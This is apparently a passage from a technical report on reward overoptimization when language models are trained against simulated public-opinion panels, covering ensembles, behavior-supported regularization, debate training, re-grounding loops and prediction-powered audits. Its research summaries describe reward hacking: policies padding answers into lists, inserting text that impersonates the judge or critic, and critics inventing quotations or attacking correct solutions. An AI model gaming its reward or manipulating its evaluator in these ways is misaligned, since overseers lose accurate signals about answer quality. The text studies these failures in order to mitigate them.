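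The experiments by Bakker and colleagues and the Supernotes study both compared selected texts with unselected ones from the same model, and real people preferred the selected texts. A simulated jury can therefore be accurate enough to improve real approval. But in the experiments where researchers knew the true score, it also rose at first and fell only with further optimization, so a positive result at one low level of optimization does not show where the peak is.

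Choosing the best of 16 or 100 texts is weak optimization, and every candidate is something the original model would write. A very rare pattern that the simulator greatly overrates would seldom appear among the candidates, but reinforcement learning could make it common.

The Community Writer may have been through stronger optimization, but its published results cannot show whether CN Grok learned to exploit errors in predictions of helpfulness. The filters and early deletions remove many failures before they affect what the public sees, which is useful but makes the system's success rate a poor measure of how training changed the writer. If the writer and the filters learned from the same ratings, they may also share errors, and the filters would then pass notes that exploit those errors.

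Success on Community Notes also does not rule out panel error, since contributors on both sides may approve of a false note. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study appeared before X allowed AI writers, and Miller and colleagues report no similar check of the Community Writer's notes. It is therefore unknown whether training on ratings has increased this kind of panel error.

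Notes may also be an easier case than a chatbot's answers to political questions. A note is short, corrects a specific claim and usually links to a source that raters can open. An answer about conscription may weigh values for several paragraphs, with nothing comparable to check. The model being trained then has more ways to sound balanced without being useful, and the simulator has less information for detecting this.

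## Ensembles and other remedies that use existing panel data

A developer who suspects that a policy is exploiting its panel simulator can ask the real panel about the policy's new answers, but that takes time and money. Researchers have looked for ways to get a more reliable reward from the judgments they already have. One way is to have an ensemble of several simulators score each answer. Other methods keep the policy near answers that people have judged, adjust the reward model as the policy changes, or train a second model to criticize the policy's answers.

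The experiments below used ordinary reward models or model judges, not simulated panels. People supplied some of the training data, but models or answer keys scored the trained policies, so the results don't measure approval by real people.

### How an ensemble combines its scores

Let $R_i$ be the score that simulator $i$ gives an answer, with $k$ simulators in all. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores into one reward, here called mean, worst-case and penalized:

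$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The worst-case rule overrates an answer only if every simulator overrates it, but it can discard a good answer that one simulator underrates. The penalized rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

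Suppose four of five simulators score an evasive answer about conscription at 0.40, and the fifth, which is flawed, scores it at 0.90. All five score an honest answer at 0.45. The mean rule picks the evasive answer (0.50 against 0.45), while the worst-case rule picks the honest one (0.45 against 0.40). The variance for the evasive answer is 0.04, so the penalized rule picks the honest answer only if $\lambda$ is above 1.25. Because the variance depends on the scale of the scores, a $\lambda$ that worked for another reward model may be too small here.

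Simulators trained on comparisons also need a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If one simulator scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 12, their predictions for that comparison are identical, yet the variance between their scores is 25 for each answer. The researchers avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

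Coste and colleagues used the gold-scorer design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Each ensemble had five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

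With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The mean rule led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the worst-case and penalized rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and penalized rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times stronger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

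The penalty seems to have helped by limiting how far the policy moved toward answers on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores increased about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version was trained on. They then fine-tuned every version five times for each task, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the training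 data were human preferences.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But on these two tasks, two reward models with separate pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, so their errors differed enough for an ensemble to help. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than the unoptimized policy's in 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

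Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the human preference data were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty on their disagreement would not have prevented them.

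The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the verdict. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is especially likely if they are built on the same pretrained model, because they start with the same internal representation of text. If that representation barely distinguishes balanced answers from well-informed ones, every simulator built on it may confuse the two.

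Personas prompted on one model share even more errors, since they use identical parameters. The correlated errors in *SynthAVE* suggest that mixing model families would help only partly.

Ensembles need less computation when their members share more of the model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three scoring layers on one shared network. In long reinforcement learning runs, the gold score declined less with this ensemble than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that each had their own small set of added parameters resisted exploitation better than members that had only separate scoring layers. Sharing more of the model may therefore weaken the protection against exploitation.

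In more recent experiments, cautious ensembles did not prevent overoptimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of four reward models, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold scorer. With both the worst-case and the penalized rule, the gold score eventually fell while the reward rose. These experiments did not add a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found was needed in addition to ensembles, so the two results are compatible.

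### When disagreement is information about the public

The experiments above treated disagreement between reward models as a sign that they might be wrong. In a simulated panel, differing reactions from two panelists can be correct, because the people they represent may disagree about an answer. But if two simulators give different predictions for the same panelist, at least one is wrong.

Suppose a developer builds three complete panel simulators, each of which makes predictions for two equally large groups, A and B. The table shows two answers with the same mean score.

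| Answer | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.9, B 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Uncertain | A 0.9, B 0.9 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.1, B 0.1 | 0.5 |

Let $p_{g,i}$ be the approval that simulator $i$ predicts for group $g$, $\bar p_g$ the average for that group and $\bar p$ the average of all the scores. With $G$ groups and $k$ simulators, the total variance splits into two parts:

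$$V_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g (\bar p_g - \bar p)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{Gk}\sum_{g,i}(p_{g,i} - \bar p_g)^2}_{\text{between simulators}}$$

The divisive answer's variance of 0.16 is entirely between groups, while the uncertain answer's variance of about 0.107 is entirely between simulators. With $\lambda = 1$, penalizing total variance lowers the divisive answer's score to 0.34 and the uncertain answer's to 0.39, so the divisive answer loses more even though the simulators agree about it. Penalizing only the variance between simulators leaves the divisive answer at 0.50 and lowers only the uncertain one.

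Penalizing the total would steer the policy away from positions that divide the public and toward answers that leave everyone equally lukewarm. A developer may have good reasons to discourage divisive answers, but the rule for combining panelists' verdicts is the place to do that, because doing it through a technical safeguard would obscure a decision about how to treat minorities.

The score also depends on whether the developer averages the simulators before or after applying the scoring rule. Suppose the rule scores an answer by its less favorable group. One simulator predicts 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B, and another predicts the reverse. Both predict that one group will reject the answer, but they differ on which. If the developer averages the predictions first, both groups receive 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If the developer applies the rule to each simulator's predictions first,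 both results are 0.1, so the combined score is 0.1 and still reflects the predicted rejection.

A worst-case ensemble can also underestimate approval. Taking the lowest prediction for each group separately gives a mean of 0.1, although both simulators predict that half the panel will approve. The developer should instead calculate each simulator's score for the whole panel and then take the lowest, which is 0.5 under the mean rule.

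Separating the two kinds of disagreement does not reveal a stereotype that all the simulators share. Suppose group A's real approval of the divisive answer is 0.6, but the simulators all predict 0.9 because they exaggerate how much its members like patriotic language. Overall real approval is then 0.35, while simulated approval remains 0.50. The variance between simulators is still zero and the total variance is still 0.16, so both penalties are the same as if the prediction were correct. Only real judgments from group A could show the error.

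This also limits what one can infer from Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments, which reversed labels at random, as if every annotator sometimes made mistakes. Opponents of conscription don't disagree with supporters at random, and a simulator that treats their objections as noise will average them away. The 75% improvement, which was measured with random errors, is therefore not evidence about a divided public.

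### Keeping the policy near familiar answers

A policy can also avoid some simulator errors by giving answers similar to those the simulator learned from. To identify such answers, Dai and colleagues gave the reward model a second output, $\beta$, that predicts the next token in the answers from its training data. An answer counts as supported if $\beta$ gives every token in it a positive probability. During training, the reward model agreed with the gold scorer in 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones.

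Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), changes how reinforcement learning estimates the value $Q$ of adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the usual estimate, which is the immediate reward $r$ plus a discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected value of continuing from the new text $s'$. The second line assigns the lowest possible value to an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid it. In practice, language models give every token some positive probability, so a developer needs a cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

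A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model, even toward good answers that the reward model can judge accurately. BSPO allows such movement. In tests with three sizes of reward model, the gold scores of policies trained with BSPO rose throughout training, while most of the alternatives, including ordinary KL penalties, led to overoptimization. BSPO also remained effective at KL distances where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse. Dai and colleagues caution that human preferences vary more than a gold model's scores.

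For a panel simulator, BSPO should work best against strange text, such as repeated rare tokens or instructions addressed to the judge. It protects less against bland agreement, which uses ordinary phrases and probably appears in many of the answers that panelists have judged. The reward model was also wrong in about a quarter of comparisons involving supported answers, and training can exploit those errors. The method also needs a collection of judged answers to define what is familiar, and personas that a developer has only prompted do not come with one.

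### Reweighting old judgments as the policy changes

A reward model with limited capacity cannot fit every kind of answer equally well. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on the starting policy's answers, which may matter little once the policy has changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited judgments of the old answers need not solve this problem. They periodically retrain the reward model on the same judgments, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is still likely to write. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, the weight is

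$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. If one answer has become four times as likely and the other half as likely, the judgment counts double.

In the main experiment, a gold model supplied the preferences and evaluated the results. The researchers trained a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, retraining the reward model twice during the process. The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as annotator and evaluator, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%.

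Reweighting may explain only a minor part of this improvement. The probabilities of whole answers can change so much that a few judgments would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A weight of $e^{-100}$, which would otherwise eliminate a judgment, then becomes about 0.90. They also made the KL penalty at each stage measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. That test used only one random seed, so exactly how much each change contributed is uncertain.

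A panel's old judgments may also be unsuitable for the method. The method requires the probability of each judged answer under the model that wrote it, which a developer may not have if the answers came from several companies' chatbots or from people. If the policy has begun to invent statistics but none of the judged answers contains invented statistics, reweighting the old judgments won't show how citizens react to such answers.

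### Reward models that use the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method meant to keep a reward model up to date. R2M passes the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes while processing an answer, to a small component added to the reward model. After each training step, the method updates this component and the scoring layer but leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged.

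The updates require no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the answer with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. A second training term widens the differences between scores in a group, so the policy still receives a clear signal when its answers become similar.

On a test set of preferences, R2M raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. It also improved the policies' benchmark results. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as the judge, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 30.2% with a fixed reward model to 38.2% with R2M. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, raised it to just 31.8%. With random noise in place of the hidden states, the win rate fell to 26.4%, so the states seem to contain useful information.

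These results are weaker evidence against overoptimization, because experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that neither a judge's accuracy on fixed answers nor a policy's benchmark results reliably indicates it. R2M could also reinforce an existing bias. If a panel simulator overrates flattery, a flattering answer will often score highest in its group. R2M will then label that answer as preferred and train the simulator to prefer it more strongly, raising its score further above the others.

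Huang and colleagues argue that widening the differences does no systematic harm when two answers are equally good, because random errors favor each equally often. The argument holds for independent noise that averages zero, but not for an error that always favors the more flattering answer.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

A developer can also help the judge by giving it an argument against each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea, called debate, on mathematics problems. They trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write solutions as the generator and to argue that they are wrong as the critic. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), reads the solution and the criticism and gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward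 is the share $r$ of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's is $1 - r$. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The added stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

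The policy trained without a critic learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete. Averaging eight verdicts from the same judge did not prevent this. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that single policies trained directly on a language model's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. The experiments support this for one kind of task and closely related models.

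Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Asking for solutions in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell rapidly. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn during training worked no better than no critic, so the critic apparently has to adapt as the policy changes.

#### The critic can exploit the judge too

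The critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not the solution is wrong. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalizing critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also prevented detailed explanations. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it eventually learned to attack them anyway.

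When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought the final accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a single critique, but both roles now used capital letters and aggressive language. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which debate improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

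#### Why a debate about values is harder

A critic could point out an invented statistic or a missing argument in an answer about conscription. But a list of evidence, like the one behind the penalties in Wei and colleagues' study, can't settle whether duty to one's country outweighs personal freedom. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when there is no objective answer.

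Simulated panelists may be especially poor judges of such a debate, since most agents in the Korean nuclear study switched sides after reading an opposing argument labeled as their own. A critic could learn to exploit similar weaknesses, and the policy might then learn to avoid any position that someone could attack.

Debate also requires the simulator to predict how panelists would react to an answer after reading a critique of it. Existing panel judgments cannot establish whether these predictions are realistic, because the panelists rated the answers without critiques. Before training with debate, a developer would need to show real panelists some answers together with the critiques.

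## Returning to real panels during training

Re-grounding means showing the policy's new answers to real people and correcting the simulator with their verdicts. The developer has to do this to learn how citizens react to a kind of answer that the policy only began to write during training, because reweighting old panel judgments or adding an ensemble cannot show it.

Tests that the simulator passed before training can't replace checks against real panels during training, because they covered only the starting policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers can wrongly estimate how to update the policy once training has changed it.

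### The re-grounding loop

One round of re-grounding has six steps:

1. Train the policy against the simulator for a limited stretch, for example until the KL divergence has grown by a fixed amount.
2. Draw a random sample of the current policy's answers to prompts that were not used in training.
3. Have real panelists judge the sample without telling them which model wrote it.
4. Compare their verdicts with the simulator's scores to estimate the gap.
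5. Add the new judgments to the simulator's training data and refit it.
6. Continue training, return to an earlier copy of the policy, or stop.

The developer has to estimate the gap before refitting the simulator, because a simulator that has already learned from the new verdicts will predict them too well and make the gap look smaller than it is. After refitting, the developer won't know the size of the new gap until the panel judges another sample.

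### Four rounds with a gold scorer

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well repeated rounds of RLHF prevent overoptimization. A 7-billion-parameter gold scorer stood in for people. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold scorer chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

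In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences, provided each round started from the original policy. The gap between the reward model and the gold scorer also shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third. Re-grounding let the policy move further safely, but some overoptimization remained in every version. In each round, the two sets of scores drifted apart again when the policy moved far from the answers the reward model had learned from.

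Pooling the judgments from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, since the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so judgments of current answers seem to help even when their number stays the same.

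Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful. Averaging their scores or their parameters gave no clear improvement over the latest model alone. But with larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable method. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters improved results steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs. A developer should therefore save copies of the policy during training and return to one from before the decline, since a better simulator may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit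 a worse one.

However, restarting discards what the policy has learned, and Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far optimization can go. Their gold scorer also applied the same standard throughout, whereas a real panel's opinions can change between rounds. Because old judgments never went out of date, the experiment favors pooling.

#### Why the loop may not settle

Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later have to predict. A reward model is performatively stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's new answers leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges quickly to such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can violate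 this condition, because a slight correction may make a different exploit score highest. Even a stable reward model would only be the best of its kind for the answers it leads the policy to give, and it could still contain errors.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write replies to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a counseling benchmark judged by a model, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With a different model as the judge, it fell from 3.85 to 3.54. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

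The researchers then used examples of the exploited habits to build about 15,000 new pairs of answers, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test data barely changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploited habits were new.

This is limited evidence against re-grounding because no psychologists judged the new pairs. For each pair, the researchers chose a preferred answer that showed none of the known habits and that the old reward model had scored highly, so the new data could pass on any errors they had not yet discovered. They also retrained only once. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot assume a simulator is safe after correcting its known flaws.

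Baldo and colleagues had more success with frequent checks during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's answers and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. Another model then checked every new answer for these habits and lowered the answer's reward for each one it found. With these penalties, the final benchmark score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. For a public panel, a similar monitor could look for suspicious habits between rounds of human judgment, but it would not show whether citizens mind them.

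### Correcting simulated approval with a small audit

The fourth step of the loop requires an estimate of real approval from a few human judgments. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines a large set of model predictions with a small set of human answers. Suppose the simulator scores $N$ answers from the current policy, and real panelists judge a separate random sample of $n$ answers that the simulator also scores. If $f$ is an answer's simulated approval and $y$ its real approval, the corrected estimate is

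$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

$\lambda$ determines how much weight the simulator receives. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the average of the human judgments. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the simulator's average minus the amount by which the simulator overrated the audited answers.

For example, suppose average simulated approval is 0.72 over all outputs. On 200 audited outputs, simulated approval is 0.73 and real approval is 0.61. The simulator is therefore 0.12 too high on the audited answers, and the corrected estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is

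$$0.72 - (0.73 - 0.61) = 0.60$$

If the differences between simulated and real approval have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.028$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.545 to 0.655. This calculation assumes that the audited judgments are independent. It also ignores the error in the overall mean of 0.72, but that error is tiny if the simulator scores thousands of outputs.

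If each audited output gets one yes-or-no verdict, the human judgments alone would have a standard error of about 0.034. The developer would need roughly 300 judgments instead of 200 to reach 0.028 without the simulator.

The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. But a simulator whose errors vary widely from answer to answer can make the estimate less precise than the human judgments alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. When $N$ is very large, the variance is lowest at

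$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

so a simulator that cannot tell which answers people prefer receives a weight of zero.

#### How much the simulator contributes

In practice, the simulator often contributes little to the corrected estimate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of simulating respondents, including personas and fine-tuning, on one question about diet and two about economics and politics. Without correction, the estimates missed the true average by 35 to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned $\lambda$ reduced the error to 3 to 5%.

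The gain in precision was much smaller. On average, adding simulated answers improved precision as much as collecting 1 to 7% more human answers would have, and the best result was equivalent to 14% more. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone, as if the researchers had thrown away a third or more of the human answers. The 50% gain in the example above is therefore optimistic, and a developer should plan an audit as if the simulator will save few human judgments.

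Other work also finds that simulated respondents can replace only a few people. Huang and colleagues estimated how many human respondents a simulation is worth. On questions about public opinion in the United States, GPT-4o was worth about 58, the most of the eight models they tested. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 students or fewer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with real survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81 on the paper's overall measure, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82), while the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

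The number of human judgments needed varies from audit to audit. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists the response rate, the variability of the answers and the subgroup of interest among the factors that determine it.

#### Which questions need the most judgments

The developer can make better use of a limited budget by asking more people about questions on which the simulator is less informative. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, derive a rule for this. Let $A_q$ be the variance that remains in question $q$ after making the best use of the simulator, $w_q$ the importance of the question and $c_q$ the cost of one answer. The number of human answers should then follow

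$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

If one question has four times as much remaining variance as another, it should receive twice as many judgments. The remaining variance is unknown before anyone has answered the question, so the researchers used earlier surveys to predict it from the question's wording. Compared with dividing the budget equally and ignoring the simulator, their method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in a behavioral survey and by 10.5% in a political one. Applying the correction but dividing the budget equally reduced it by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing how many human judgments to collect for each question.

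The best weight for the simulator was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second. In the political survey, the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone on polarized questions such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza. Answers about conscription may therefore need far more real judgments than answers about less divisive subjects.

#### Keeping the audit separate from the simulator's training

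Prediction-powered inference requires human judgments that the simulator has not learned from, so a developer with a fixed set has to divide it. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues found the lowest bias when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but more biased. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead proposes training several models, each on a different part of the data, and correcting each one with the part it has not seen. In its tests, this gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than a single split.

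The re-grounding loop reduces this conflict because the developer can use each judgment first to measure the old simulator's error and then to help train the new one. Only the final policy needs judgments that the developer never uses for refitting.

### When to stop

Repeating the audit at several checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) shows whether the gains in simulated approval are real. In the following invented example, the developer audits 200 outputs from each checkpoint and does not refit the simulator between audits.

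| Checkpoint | Simulated approval | Gap in the audit | Corrected approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Real approval falls when the gap grows faster than simulated approval. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, simulated approval rises by 0.04 and the gap by 0.06, so the corrected estimate drops by 0.02. A simple rule would be to return to checkpoint 2 at this point, refit the simulator and train again from there. If real approval still does not improve, the developer stops and keeps checkpoint 2.

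But 200 judgments per checkpoint are too few to apply this rule with confidence. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.028, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.04. The drop from 0.62 to 0.60 could easily be chance, and so could the drop to 0.56 at checkpoint 4. The gap's growth from 0.01 to 0.12 is much clearer, at 2.75 standard errors. The developer can therefore use the gap as an early warning, then collect more judgments of the checkpoints around the suspected peak.

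With a standard deviation of 0.4, a developer needs about 1,000 judgments per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall, compared with about 1,530 without the simulator. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one, so the developer should set a stricter threshold for each test. The checkpoint with the highest estimate will also tend to look better than it is, and the developer can correct for this by re-estimating its score on a fresh sample.

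If the developer refits the simulator after every round, each gap measures a different simulator, so the gaps no longer form one series. The stopping rule should then compare only the corrected estimates of real approval.

#### Small groups

An audit large enough for the whole panel can be far too small for its groups. If supporters of conscription make up 60% of the panel and opponents 40%, 200 judgments include about 120 from supporters and 80 from opponents, with standard errors of 0.037 and 0.045. A group that makes up 5% of the panel contributes about ten judgments, with a standard error of 0.13. The simulator could overrate this group's approval by 0.20 without the audit clearly showing it.

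Applying the panel's average correction to every group can increase the error for some of them. When Krsteski and colleagues did this in the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To estimate each group as precisely as the whole panel in the example, the developer needs about 200 judgments from each group and then has to weight them by the groups' shares of the population. Precise estimates for each group are especially important under a cross-group rule.

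### What repeated panels can miss

At $1 per judgment, auditing ten checkpoints with 1,000 judgments each costs $10,000. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, since recruiting a representative sample and collecting its verdicts can take days. If training continues in the meantime, the results will apply to an earlier version of the policy. The developer can reduce this problem by saving the audited copy and returning to it if the results are bad.

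Public opinion may also change between rounds. If a war breaks out, approval of answers that favor conscription could rise even though the model has not changed. Each round should therefore include some answers that the panel judged at the start. If their ratings change, either opinion or the panel itself has shifted, and old judgments on that topic may no longer be suitable for training the simulator.

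Panelists can tire, rush or learn to recognize a model's style. Replacing some of them each round helps, provided the panel keeps a similar makeup. Comparing new and returning panelists' ratings of the same answers can show whether experience has changed how people judge. Community Notes has a continuing supply of human ratings, but they come from self-selected volunteers.

Random samples also miss rare flaws. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous falsehood, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a panelist would still have to notice it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreements between automated judges, as well as answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. A developer could send such answers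 to the panel in addition to the random sample. Because these answers are selected for being unusual, the developer should leave the panel's verdicts on them out of the average gap unless it corrects for that selection.

#### Informing the panel

Collecting more judgments from real panels does not remove the panels' own errors, and refitting the simulator on those judgments can make the problem worse. If citizens approve of an answer because they believe an invented statistic about military recruitment, the refitted simulator will predict their mistaken approval more accurately, and further training may reward the false statistic more reliably.

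The developer could measure the panel error by asking people for a second verdict after they read a fact check, but they may hesitate to contradict their first one. The developer can avoid this by showing the fact check to a random half of the panel from the start. This requires more people, because with 100 judgments in each half, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.07.

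The developer could then train the simulator on the informed verdicts. The policy would get less reward for falsehoods that the fact checks expose, but it could still be rewarded for those they miss. Whoever writes the fact checks would also influence the reward, and a misleading fact check could change the verdict. Having people from both camps review the fact checks would reduce this risk.

An informed panel's approval is also a different measure from an ordinary reader's, so the developer should report both. But information does not necessarily change people's minds on a disputed policy. In the Korean deliberation on nuclear power, presentations and study materials moved support by only about two points.
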